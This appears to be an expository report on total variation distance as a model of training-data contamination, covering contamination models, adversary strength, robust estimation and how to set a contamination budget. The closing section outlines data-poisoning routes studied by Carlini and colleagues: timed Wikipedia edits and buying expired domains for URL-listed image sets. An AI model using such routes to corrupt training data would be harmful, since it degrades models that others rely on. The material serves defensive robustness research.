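# Total variation distance as a measure of training-data contamination: models, limits and robustness certificates

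## What total variation distance measures in a training set

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Probability theorists use it to work out how many shuffles make a deck of cards random. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use it to describe training data that may be partly wrong.

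Training sets can contain wrong data because sensors fail, annotators misread photographs, and web scrapers collect pages written to mislead models trained on them, a practice called data poisoning. People who use a dataset seldom know which examples are bad, but they may be willing to assume that the bad examples make up at most some share of it, say 1%. This share is the contamination budget, ε. Total variation distance turns the budget into a statement about probabilities, which can then be used in proofs.

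### The clean distribution, the contaminated distribution and the sample

The learner wants to know about the clean distribution, P, but the training data come from the contaminated distribution, P'. The sample is the finite list of examples in the training file. A budget in total variation distance limits how far P' can be from P. Nobody observes either distribution directly, so nobody can simply calculate the distance between them from the sample.

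The total variation distance between the file itself and P is useless for measuring contamination. Suppose P is a normal distribution and the file holds 50,000 uncorrupted draws from it. A random row of the file matches a number in the file with probability 1, and a fresh draw from P does so with probability 0, so the distance is 1 although nothing is wrong. The distance is informative between two files of equal length. Altering 500 rows out of 50,000 moves the distribution of a randomly chosen row by at most 500/50,000, or 1%.

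Two learning problems serve as examples. The first is to estimate the unknown mean μ of P, a one-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The second is to train a classifier on 50,000 labelled examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a class, such as "cat". Here P is a distribution over pairs, so an event may concern the input, the label or both. If the clean labels are always right and a careless annotator mislabels 1% of the examples, the event "the label is wrong" has probability 0 under P and 0.01 under P'. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.01.

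### Three equivalent definitions

The definition by events reads

TV(P, P') = max over events A of |P(A) − P'(A)|.

(Strictly the maximum is a supremum, though for the distributions here some event attains it.) When P and P' have densities p and p', the same number is half the area between the two curves:

TV(P, P') = ½ ∫ |p(x) − p'(x)| dx.

The University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p' assign to the same event equals half the integral of |p − p'|. The difference is largest for the region where p is at least as high as p'. Adding any other point to that region would lower the difference, and so would removing a point where p is strictly higher. Both curves enclose an area of 1, so the total excess of p over p' on this region equals the total excess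 of p' over p on the rest. The integral counts both excesses, so it must be halved to give the difference.

The remaining definition needs the idea of a coupling. A coupling of P and P' is a recipe for drawing a pair (X, Y) such that X, looked at alone, has distribution P and Y, looked at alone, has distribution P'. Within the pair the two may depend on each other in any way at all. The distance is then the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling achieves:

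TV(P, P') = min over couplings of Pr[X ≠ Y].

Coins show how this works. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, couple a fair coin, Bernoulli(1/2), with a slightly biased one, Bernoulli(1/2 + ε), where the number in brackets is the probability of heads. One way to do it is to pick a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1, let X be heads when U is below 1/2, and let Y be heads when U is below 1/2 + ε. The coins then disagree only when U lands in the strip of width ε between the two thresholds. For a bias of 0.1, Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, give the full table of joint probabilities:

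| | Y = heads | Y = tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X = tails | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The row totals are the fair coin's distribution, and the column totals are the biased coin's. The coins disagree with probability 0.1. The probability of heads also differs by 0.1 between the coins, and half the sum of absolute differences is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Two independent flips would also be a valid coupling, but they would disagree half of the time, which is more than necessary.

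The same construction works in general. The overlap, the region under both curves p and p', has area 1 − TV(P, P'). With that probability, we draw one value from the overlap and use it for both X and Y. Otherwise, we draw X from the region under p but above p', and Y from the region under p' but above p. No coupling can make X and Y equal with higher probability, because for any event A, P(A) − P'(A) is at most the probability that X lies in A and Y does not, which can happen only when X and Y differ.

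This is the most useful definition for judging a dataset. Let X be the example that should have arrived and Y the one that did. The distance is the smallest share of examples that someone must change to turn clean data into the data at hand. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes it similarly, treating one distribution as a copy of the other with a small probability of error.

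Total variation distance does not depend on how much each example changes. Rounding Gaussian measurements to two decimals moves no value by more than 0.005, yet the probability that a value is a whole number of hundredths rises from 0 to 1, so the distance between the original and rounded distributions is 1. Total variation distance therefore suits data in which a few examples may be arbitrarily wrong, but it poorly describes data in which every example is slightly off. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* treats such small, widespread errors as a separate problem of numerical stability.

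Total variation distances from successive changes add up in the worst case. If a scraper moves the distribution by at most 1% and a labelling contractor then moves the result by at most 2%, then by the triangle inequality the final distribution is within 3% of the clean one.

### Huber's mixture

The oldest formal model of contaminated data is a mixture. Each example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so that

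P' = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Q can be any distribution. It may describe the output of a broken sensor that always reads zero, or a set of photographs that an attacker chose carefully. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, trace the formula to two papers by Peter Huber. One of them, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), is about estimating the centre of a contaminated normal distribution and cites a 1960 survey by John Tukey for background. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the field because it gave the first encompassing mathematical definitions of approximate validity for a statistical model.

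The other paper, Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), is about how to decide between two hypotheses when the true distribution lies only somewhere near one of them. According to Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Huber solved the problem for both the mixture neighbourhood and the set of all distributions within total variation distance ε of the ideal one.

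One line connects them. For every event A,

|P'(A) − P(A)| = |(1 − ε)P(A) + εQ(A) − P(A)| = ε|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ ε.

Every Huber mixture therefore lies within distance ε of P. Maximising over A also gives the exact distance, ε · TV(Q, P), which reaches ε only when Q and P have no outcomes in common. Bad data that resemble good data contribute less to the distance than their number suggests. A distribution within ε of P need not be a Huber mixture, because it may keep less than a share 1 − ε of P's probability at some points. Vallinayagam and colleagues note that a Huber mixture must keep at least that share at every point. The advantage an adversary gains from deleting data as well as adding it matters when choosing a contamination model.

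"Huber contamination" usually means the mixture, as it does in Chen and colleagues and *Introduction to Robust Statistics*. Hopkins and colleagues use the term for a stronger model, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces part of it.

Data can differ from the assumed distribution without an attacker. A statistician may assume that the data are Gaussian when the true distribution is only close to Gaussian. Hopkins and colleagues point out that this error, which they call model misspecification, was the original reason for studying the subject. The same mathematics applies to a poisoned dataset and to one that nobody has tampered with but whose distribution is within 1% of the assumed one in total variation distance.

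### From a share of probability to a number of examples

Total variation distance compares the distributions of a single draw. Applying the best coupling independently to each of n examples extends the comparison to a dataset. This gives n pairs, each with one clean and one contaminated example, and the two examples in a pair differ with probability TV(P, P'). If that distance is exactly ε, the number of differing pairs follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability ε.

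For the classifier, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, so the expected number of changed examples is 50,000 × 0.01 = 500. The standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = √495, or about 22. In roughly 95% of datasets, between 456 and 544 examples are changed.

A dataset from P' thus looks exactly like a dataset from P in which someone has replaced about 500 rows. The University of Washington notes use a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent events, to limit how far the number of changes is likely to exceed its expected value, εn. For any c > 0, the chance that it exceeds (1 + c)εn shrinks exponentially in c²εn when c is small. A common version of the bound puts the probability of 1,000 or more changes, double the expected number, at no more than e^(−500/3), about 10⁻⁷². A method that tolerates a fixed number of replaced rows therefore also tolerates a shifted distribution,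 provided that the fixed number is slightly above the expected number of changes.

The budget ε limits how much contamination the dataset contains, not the probability that it contains any. At a distance of 1%, some contamination is practically certain, because the chance that all 50,000 pairs agree under this coupling is 0.99^50,000, or about 10⁻²¹⁸. The pairs exist only in the proof, and nothing in the actual file marks which 500 rows were changed.

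### The distance between two Gaussians

In the problem of estimating a mean, the distance has a simple formula. Take two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose means lie Δ apart. Their densities cross once, halfway between the means, so the best event is "the value lies below the midpoint". The Gaussian with the lower mean gives that event probability Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. The one with the higher mean gives it Φ(−Δ/2), which equals 1 − Φ(Δ/2). Subtracting,

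TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

If the common standard deviation σ is not 1, Δ/σ replaces Δ in the formula. When Δ is small, the formula is approximately Δ/√(2π), or about 0.4Δ. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) states this approximation for Gaussians in any number of dimensions with identity covariance, where Δ is the Euclidean distance between the mean vectors.

| Gap between means, Δ | Exact distance | Approximation Δ/√(2π) |
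|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 |

The top row matters most for a budget of 1%. Changing one example in a hundred can turn a Gaussian into another whose mean is 0.025 standard deviations away, which is why no estimator can avoid some error.

The table also quantifies the earlier remark about bad data that resemble good data. Suppose 1% of the examples come from a Gaussian whose mean is one standard deviation too high. The distance between P and P' is then 0.01 × 0.383, or about 0.004. If an attacker planted 500 such rows among 50,000, about 190 well-chosen changes could have produced the same distribution.

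### One bad point, the mean and the median

Small distances do not guarantee small errors. Take eleven measurements from a Gaussian with true mean 0:

−1.6, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5.

The eleven values have a mean of 0.03 and a median of 0.1. Replacing −1.6 with 1,000 raises the mean to 91.1 but moves the median only to the next value in order, 0.3. Replacing −1.6 with a million would raise the mean above 90,000 and still leave the median at 0.3.

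Collecting more data does not remove the error that contamination causes in the mean. If 1% of the probability sits at the value 1,000 and the rest follows a standard Gaussian, the contaminated distribution P' has mean 10, and averaging a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 10. The median of P' solves 0.99 · Φ(t) = 0.5, which gives t ≈ 0.013. Increasing the bad value beyond 1,000 raises the mean without limit but does not change the median.

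Huber had found the same weakness in the classical test between two hypotheses. The test multiplies one likelihood ratio per observation, so a single extremely small or large ratio can outweigh all the others. To prevent this, Huber clipped each ratio at fixed lower and upper limits.

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of an event can differ between P and P'. The median depends only on the probabilities of events of the form "the value lies below t", and each of these shifts by at most ε. A mean also depends on how large the values are, which the distance does not limit. If all the values lie between a and b, however, the mean can differ between P and P' by at most ε(b − a).

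The error rate of a classifier is the mean of a quantity that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. At a budget of 1%, a fixed classifier that errs on 6% of clean examples errs on between 5% and 7% of examples in the contaminated data. This range assumes that the classifier was chosen before the contaminated data arrived. If the classifier is trained on those data, the 500 bad examples influence which classifier training produces, and its error on clean examples can rise by more than one percentage point.

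## Choosing a contamination model

The harm that a contamination budget of 1% allows depends on what the adversary may do with it. An adversary who can only add fake photographs to a training set is weaker than one who can also remove real ones. An adversary who sees the finished training set before choosing which photographs to replace is stronger still. By convention, "adversary" here covers broken sensors and careless annotators as well as attackers.

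Choosing a contamination model means deciding whether the adversary can add, delete or replace examples, whether it can change inputs or only labels, and whether it sees the sample before acting. These decisions should be based on how the data were collected. When in doubt, it is safer to assume the stronger adversary, because a guarantee against it also covers the weaker ones.

### Adding, deleting and replacing

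Huber's mixture describes an adversary who only adds, and who can therefore dilute the clean data but cannot remove any particular part of them.

In subtractive contamination, the opposite case, the data come from P conditioned on an event of probability at least 1 − ε, so the adversary discards up to a share ε of the distribution and rescales the rest. No outcome's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ε). Vallinayagam and colleagues write this factor as 1 + ε, a negligible difference when ε is small (1.0101 against 1.01 at ε = 1%).

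Under TV contamination, the adversary may choose any P' within total variation distance ε of P, so it can remove up to ε of probability from anywhere and add the same amount anywhere else.

Suppose 1% of the clean photographs, about 500 of the 50,000, show a lynx. At a budget of 1%, a Huber adversary must leave 99% of these lynxes, or about 495, although it can add 500 fakes with the same label. A subtractive adversary can delete every lynx, which makes the other classes slightly more common. A TV adversary can delete every lynx and fill the 500 places with any examples it chooses.

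The models also differ in how far an adversary can move the mean of a Gaussian. Deleting the top 1% of a standard Gaussian lowers its mean by 0.027, the most that any 1% deletion can move it, while adding 1% can move the mean any distance.

It is easy to pick too weak a model. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) motivates Huber's mixture with an election poll in which some participants hide their true opinion. The mixture fits if these participants are typical voters. But if they mostly support one candidate, honest answers naming that candidate are replaced by false ones, and TV contamination is the right model.

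### Changing only the labels

Agnostic noise affects only the labels. The learner receives independent examples whose inputs follow the clean distribution, but the labels may differ from the correct ones with probability up to ε. The adversary chooses which inputs to mislabel. It can relabel all 500 lynxes as cats, but it cannot add or remove photographs.

Random classification noise is much milder. Each label flips independently with the same probability, so the errors spread evenly over the data. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026), many efficient algorithms for two-class problems can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under such noise if the flipping probability is below one half. Two label files with the same 1% error rate can therefore pose very different problems.

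### What the adversary knows

All the adversaries so far are oblivious, meaning they commit to a distribution P' before sampling. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing how to corrupt it.

The standard adaptive model is strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects all n clean examples drawn from P and replaces up to εn of them with anything it likes. Learning theorists call this nasty noise. In the version that Blanc and colleagues use, the number of replacements is drawn from Binomial(n, ε), but the adversary still chooses which examples to replace.

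Malicious noise lies between the two. The examples arrive one at a time, and each is independently open to replacement by the adversary with probability ε. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, and it cannot choose which examples it may replace. It could replace about 5 of the 500 lynxes, whereas a nasty adversary could replace all of them.

| Model | Permitted corruption | Sees the clean sample first? | How real data might come to look like this |
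|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Add examples | No | A web scraper collects planted pages along with genuine ones |
| Subtractive contamination | Delete examples | No | A sensor fails to record readings above its range |
| TV contamination | Add and delete examples | No | A supplier drops one kind of record and invents others to fill the gap |
| Agnostic noise | Change labels | No | Annotators consistently mistake one class for another |
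| Malicious noise | Replace examples that chance selects | Only the earlier ones | Tasks go at random to contributors, 1% of whom are hostile |
| Strong contamination (nasty noise) | Replace any examples | Yes | An insider edits the finished file |
| Nasty classification noise | Change any labels | Yes | An insider edits the finished label column |

Bateni and Dalalyan also describe models that lie between Huber's mixture and strong contamination. One fixes the number of outliers in advance. Another lets the adversary coordinate the outliers without seeing the clean examples.

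Researchers use the names of these models inconsistently. Hopkins and colleagues use "Huber contamination" for strong contamination. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, write that total variation perturbations correspond to Huber's model, which blurs the difference between adding and replacing data. Readers should therefore check how "Huber contamination" is defined before applying a theorem about it.

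Most of the models in the table follow from one formula in Blanc and Valiant (2026), *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, which assigns a cost to turning an example x into an example y. The cost is 0 if x is unchanged, 1/ε for a permitted change and infinity for a forbidden one. An adaptive adversary may make any changes whose average cost over the n rows is at most 1, so it can change at most a share ε of the rows. An oblivious adversary may choose any corrupted distribution P' for which some coupling of clean and corrupted examples has expected cost at most 1. If every change is permitted, the adaptive rule gives strong contamination and the oblivious rule gives TV contamination. If only labels may change, the rules give the two kinds of label noise. Each adaptive model thus has an oblivious counterpart with the same permitted changes.

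### Strong contamination can imitate TV contamination

A method that tolerates a fixed number of replaced rows also tolerates a slightly smaller shift in the distribution. The proof for strong contamination uses the coupling to specify how an adversary replaces rows.

Let P' be any distribution within distance ε of P, with densities p' and p, and give the strong adversary a somewhat larger budget ε'. For each row x of the clean sample, the adversary keeps x with probability min(1, p'(x)/p(x)) and otherwise replaces it with a draw from the density proportional to max(p' − p, 0). The resulting rows are independent draws from P', and each differs from the original with probability at most ε.

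The number of replacements, K, is therefore binomial with mean at most εn. If K is at most ε'n, the adversary stays within its budget and produces a genuine sample from P'. If K would exceed ε'n, the adversary stops replacing rows when its budget runs out, and the file is not quite a sample from P'. The method's probability of failure on data from P' is thus at most its probability of failure under strong contamination plus the probability that K exceeds ε'n.

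For 50,000 examples and ε = 1%, a strong adversary with a budget of ε' = 1.2% may make 600 replacements, at least 100 more than the expected value of K, the number needed. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that K exceeds 600 is at most about 1 in 8,900. Equal budgets would not be enough, because K exceeds its mean almost half of the time. Vallinayagam and colleagues use this argument for hypothesis tests and show that any fixed ratio ε'/ε above 1 is enough once the sample is large.

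### What the adversary gains by seeing the sample

An oblivious adversary cannot always imitate an adaptive one. In 50,000 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 112, so an adaptive adversary who may change 500 flips can almost always make the count exactly 25,000. An oblivious adversary can only change the coin's bias, and independent flips give exactly 25,000 heads with probability at most 0.4%, whatever the bias. Only the adaptive adversary can cancel the sample's random fluctuations, because the oblivious one must act without knowing them.

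Yet ten rows picked at random from the adjusted file look almost exactly like ten independent flips. Blanc and Valiant turn this into a general theorem. Take any algorithm that uses n examples and works against an oblivious adversary. Collect a larger sample of m examples, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and run the algorithm on n rows chosen uniformly at random without replacement. For every yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether an estimate is accurate enough, the highest probability of "yes" that the adversary can bring about then differs between the two settings by at most δ, provided that m is of the order of

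n⁴ (ln r)² / δ⁴.

Here r is the largest number of values that a row may take after corruption, including its original value. It is 2 if the adversary can only delete rows, or can only flip binary labels. If the adversary can replace a row with any other, r is the number of possible rows, and ln r is proportional to the number of bits needed to store one.

A small case shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose the budget is one half and the data are fair coin flips. The adversary looks at the file and changes whichever face is rarer, so that all the flips agree. Two rows drawn from this file always match, and are equally likely to be both heads or both tails. Choosing at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin gives the same result, though no single coin does. An oblivious adversary with this budget may use either coin. At least one of them must serve the adversary's purpose as well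 as the random mixture does, so the adversary loses nothing by committing to that coin in advance.

In general, Blanc and Valiant split the possible corrupted files into groups according to the values of k randomly chosen rows. Within a typical group, n further random rows are independent up to an error of about n√(ln r / k). The group also matches a permitted oblivious corruption up to an error of about n√(k ln r / m). Reducing the first error to δ requires k of about n² ln r / δ². Substituting this k into the second error and solving for m gives the bound above.

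The theorem describes orders of growth and gives little practical guidance on subsample size. If the hidden constant were 1, with r = 2 and δ = 0.1, it would justify a subsample of fewer than two rows from a file of 50,000. Blanc and Valiant still recommend that practitioners try subsampling when they are unsure which adversary they face.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take, where the natural evidence is how often values repeat. With a million equally likely values, 10,000 draws contain about 50 repeated pairs. An adaptive adversary who may delete 100 rows can remove every repeat, which makes the set of values look far larger than it is. An oblivious adversary cannot know in advance which draws will coincide. The adaptive adversary raises the number of samples needed from roughly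 the square root of the number of values to roughly the number itself.

Gaussian mean testing shows a gap in a more common problem. The data are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors with identity covariance, and the task is to decide whether their mean is zero or has length at least α. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, determined the number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors:

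- adaptive adversary: max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)
- oblivious adversary: max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²))

When α and ε are both close to 1/√d, with α slightly larger, the oblivious formula gives about d^1.5 samples and the adaptive formula about d². If the oblivious model needs n samples, the adaptive model therefore needs about n^(4/3). With 10,000 dimensions and a budget near 1%, that is about a million samples versus a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

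The gap arises because an adaptive adversary can see the sum of the good vectors and line its own up with it. A simple test adds up all the vectors and checks whether the sum is unusually long. In high dimensions, as Canonne and colleagues explain, an oblivious adversary's vectors are almost perpendicular to the sum of the good ones, with a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01 in this example. An adaptive adversary can raise that correlation to as much as 1. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add vectors.

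Canonne and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant stress that secrecy adds little robustness. These conclusions are compatible, because an increase in sample size from n to n^(4/3) is only polynomial but can still be prohibitive in practice. For the two examples in this report, secrecy seems to offer little. Estimating a Gaussian mean takes the same order of samples whether or not the adversary sees the data. For classification, Canonne and colleagues consider a gap in sample size unlikely, because choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works even under nasty noise. Their evidence also suggests that the gap in mean testing disappears for computationally efficient tests, which appear to need the larger sample in either case.

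### Converting a budget from one model to another

Someone who cannot tell whether an adversary only adds, only deletes or does both would like to know how much the choice matters. Vallinayagam and colleagues answered this in May 2026 for the problem of deciding between two known distributions, p and q. They compare the smallest sample size at which some test has a total worst-case error of at most 1/10, adding the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. Write n_Hub(ε), n_Sub(ε) and n_TV(ε) for this size under each model. When ε is small compared with the distance between p and q (a quarter of it is the usual limit), then up to constant factors

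- n_Hub(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Hub(2ε)
- n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_TV(ε) ≤ n_Sub((2 + c)ε)
- n_Sub(ε) ≤ n_Hub(ε) ≤ n_Sub((1 + c)ε)

where c can be any fixed positive number. TV contamination at 1% is therefore no harder than Huber contamination at 2%, apart from a constant factor in the sample size.

An example with three outcomes shows where the 2 comes from. Let p give them probabilities 0.40, 0.58 and 0.02, and let q give them 0.50, 0.50 and 0. Without contamination, a single appearance of the third outcome proves that the data come from p. A TV adversary with a budget of 1% can make that outcome uninformative by lowering its probability under p to 0.01 and raising it under q to 0.01. A Huber adversary can only add, so it has to raise the probability under q until it matches what remains under p, which takes about 1.96%. A subtractive adversary has to delete the outcome from p, which takes about 2.04%. In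 the family of examples that includes this one, the required sample grows like 1/ε² under TV contamination as ε shrinks, but only like 1/ε under the other two models at the same budget.

Doubling a contamination budget can sharply increase the required sample size, because even a slight change in ε can make it jump. Whether the adversary sees the sample matters less here than in Gaussian mean testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that each adaptive model matches its oblivious counterpart after changing ε by an arbitrarily small percentage. This is compatible with the Gaussian result because the mean in Gaussian testing may point in any of countless directions, whereas here both candidate distributions are known exactly.

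The conversion may not carry over to learning when computing time is limited. Blanc and colleagues compared malicious and nasty noise for efficient learning of two-class problems. If the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, a class of functions learnable under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy. Deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution of inputs, which such an algorithm must already handle.

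If the algorithm only has to work for one fixed distribution of inputs, the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate may differ by any factor. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and a construction that hides a secret key in the labels. A malicious adversary can only add contradictory copies of an example, which show the learner that this part of the key is damaged, whereas a nasty adversary replaces the original, so the learner can't detect the damage. Blanc and colleagues describe the construction as artificial. They show that the gap shrinks to a factor of 2 for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, because a malicious adversary needs one example to cancel a genuine one and another to add its fake.

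### When total variation distance is the wrong measure

Every model above assumes that most examples are untouched. When every example changes, as with the rounded measurements in the previous section, the total variation distance can be 1 even if the errors are tiny. Chao and Dobriban give the example of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in equipment slightly alter every image.

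Wasserstein distance suits this case better. Like total variation distance, it can be defined using couplings of clean and corrupted examples, but it measures how far the examples move instead of how often they differ. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average movement over all couplings. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared movement.

The best estimator depends on the distance used to limit contamination. Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly optimal for squared error under a Wasserstein-2 limit, whatever its size. Suppose that each of 50,000 measurements with standard deviation 1 may move by up to 0.01 in Wasserstein-2 distance, even in a coordinated way. The worst root-mean-square error of the sample mean is then 0.01 + 1/√50,000, or about 0.0145. Under TV contamination, the error of the sample mean can be arbitrarily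 large.

Wasserstein distance has the opposite weakness, since it can be very large when only a small fraction of the data changes. Moving 1% of the probability from near 0 to 1,000 gives a total variation distance of only 0.01 but a Wasserstein-1 distance of about 10, which is a very large budget for data with standard deviation 1. Wasserstein distance also requires a sensible measure of how far apart two examples are, which is easier to find for temperatures than for labelled photographs.

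Total variation distance can also be too pessimistic. Suppose that a few instruments have the wrong zero point but are otherwise as noisy as the rest, so their readings have the usual distribution around a wrong centre. This is mean-shift contamination. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model in which each reading is the true mean plus noise with probability 1 − ε, and some other centre plus noise of the same kind with probability ε. This is a Huber mixture, so any guarantee for TV contamination still applies.

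Under mean-shift contamination, the error in estimating a Gaussian mean can fall to zero as the sample grows, whereas under general Huber contamination it cannot fall below a fixed multiple of ε. The observed distribution under mean-shift contamination is a convolution of the noise distribution with the distribution of the centres, at least a fraction 1 − ε of which are at the true mean. A Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product, so dividing by the known transform of the noise recovers the transform of the centres.

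The required sample size depends on the noise. Reaching an error t well below ε in one dimension takes a sample that grows exponentially in (ε/t)² for Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a sample of order ε²/t⁴ is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and for uniform noise about 1/t. If the noise has no Fourier component above some frequency, as with a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², no algorithm can reduce the error to zero. The assumption is reasonable for badly calibrated instruments whose noise is well understood, but an attacker who can write arbitrary values into the file need not satisfy it.

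## Setting the contamination budget

Every contamination model in the previous section takes ε as given. Anyone assessing a dataset of 50,000 photographs must supply a value for ε, but cannot calculate it from the photographs alone.

### Why contaminated data do not determine ε

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Under Huber contamination, both of these explanations fit perfectly:

- 0.6 = 1 × 0.6 (the clean coin is biased and ε = 0)
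- 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 (the clean coin is fair, ε = 20%, and the adversary adds only heads)

More flips would not help, because both explanations predict the same distribution of outcomes. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that ε is impossible to estimate when nothing is known about Q, the distribution of the bad data.

Knowing the shape of the clean distribution narrows the possibilities, but it may still be impossible to tell how much of a file is contaminated. A file that perfectly matches a Gaussian with mean 0 may be clean, or it may come from a Gaussian with mean 0.025 after a TV adversary has changed 1% of it.

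Data can, however, rule out budgets that are too small. If 5% of the values in a supposedly Gaussian file equal exactly 1,000, the budget must be at least 5%. Such arguments need outside knowledge of the clean distribution, either an assumed shape or a trusted sample.

### A lower bound from a trusted sample

For continuous data, measuring the total variation distance between the file and the clean distribution does not help set the budget. That distance is 1 for any finite sample, even an uncorrupted one (see the first section). *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) points out that it does not shrink as the sample grows. Comparing the file with a trusted sample does not help either, because two sets of continuous measurements almost never share a value, so their distance is also 1.

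The trouble is that total variation distance considers every event, including "the value is one of the 50,000 numbers in this file". Zhu and colleagues therefore use a weaker distance that considers only threshold events:

TV_H(P, P') = max over f in H and thresholds t of |P(f(X) ≥ t) − P'(f(X) ≥ t)|.

Here H is a chosen set of functions that each turn an example into a number. For one-dimensional measurements, f(x) = x is enough, and the events have the form "the value is at least t". For vectors, H might contain the projections onto every direction. This distance never exceeds the full total variation distance because it is computed over fewer events.

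The threshold distance between a distribution and n draws from it is of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the events, the largest number of points that the events can separate in every possible way. For thresholds on a line, d is 1, because no event of the form "at least t" contains the smaller of two points without the larger. By a standard inequality, this distance is then below 1.36/√n with 95% probability, or 0.6% for 50,000 measurements. If the file differs from a known clean distribution by 1.5% at some threshold, the contamination is therefore at least 0.9% in total variation distance.

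For photographs, a classifier can find a suitable event. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, start from a classifier that tries to tell trusted examples from suspect ones. The share of trusted examples it identifies correctly, plus the corresponding share for suspect examples, minus 1, gives a lower bound on the distance after sampling error is also subtracted. The calculation must use examples that the classifier was not trained on. As *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains, the bound equals the true distance only if the classifier is the best possible.

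Michel and Näf test a classifier-based lower bound on total variation distance using 10,000 clean vectors and 10,000 vectors with 1% contamination. The true distance is 0.97%. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, their classifier does no better than guessing, so the lower bound is zero. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flags 13 vectors from the clean set and 75 from the contaminated set, a difference of 0.62%. If they had fixed that cutoff in advance, subtracting a 95% margin for sampling error would leave a bound of about 0.47%, roughly half the true value. They also construct a bound that remains valid when the same data are used to choose the cutoff.

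No comparable calculation gives an upper bound. An adversary could draw a trillion values from P, store them, and fill the file with random picks from that list. The distribution of these picks is at distance 1 from P, since P gives the list probability 0. Yet 50,000 picks have only about a 0.1% chance of containing a repeated value, and without a repeat they look exactly like clean data. Upper bounds are possible when an example can take only a few values, such as ten class labels, but label frequencies stay the same if an adversary swaps the labels on equal numbers of cats and dogs.

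The trusted sample must also represent the clean distribution. If staff took the trusted photographs in summer and the rest of the file covers the whole year, a classifier will misclassify clean winter photographs as contamination.

Checking a random sample by hand can give an upper bound on the fraction of wrong labels. If inspectors check 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find four mistakes, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.92% of all labels are wrong. This bound covers only errors that inspectors can recognise, and it does not account for examples that an adversary deleted.

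### Counting what an outsider could change

For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to start with where the data came from. Suppose 46,000 of the 50,000 photographs come from the company's own cameras, 3,500 from a licensed archive and 500 from web pages that anyone can edit. Someone who trusts the first two sources can set the budget at 500/50,000, or 1%. If training uses each web photograph four times and the others once, the web photographs' share rises to 2,000/51,500, or 3.9%.

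When an outsider can change only a fraction of a source, the budget is that fraction multiplied by the source's share of the dataset. For example, many training sets include periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker who edits articles just before the snapshot reaches them could corrupt 6.5% of English articles before moderators react, if Wikipedia did not limit or block the edits. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, which gives a budget of about 4.9% if the altered articles are of average length. In Dolma 3, a recent open training set for language models, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents, so the same attack gives a budget of about 0.004%.

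Carlini and colleagues also studied image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Users download the images later, after some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace its images. The table gives the shares they measured for five datasets and the approximate number of images that $1,000 would have bought.

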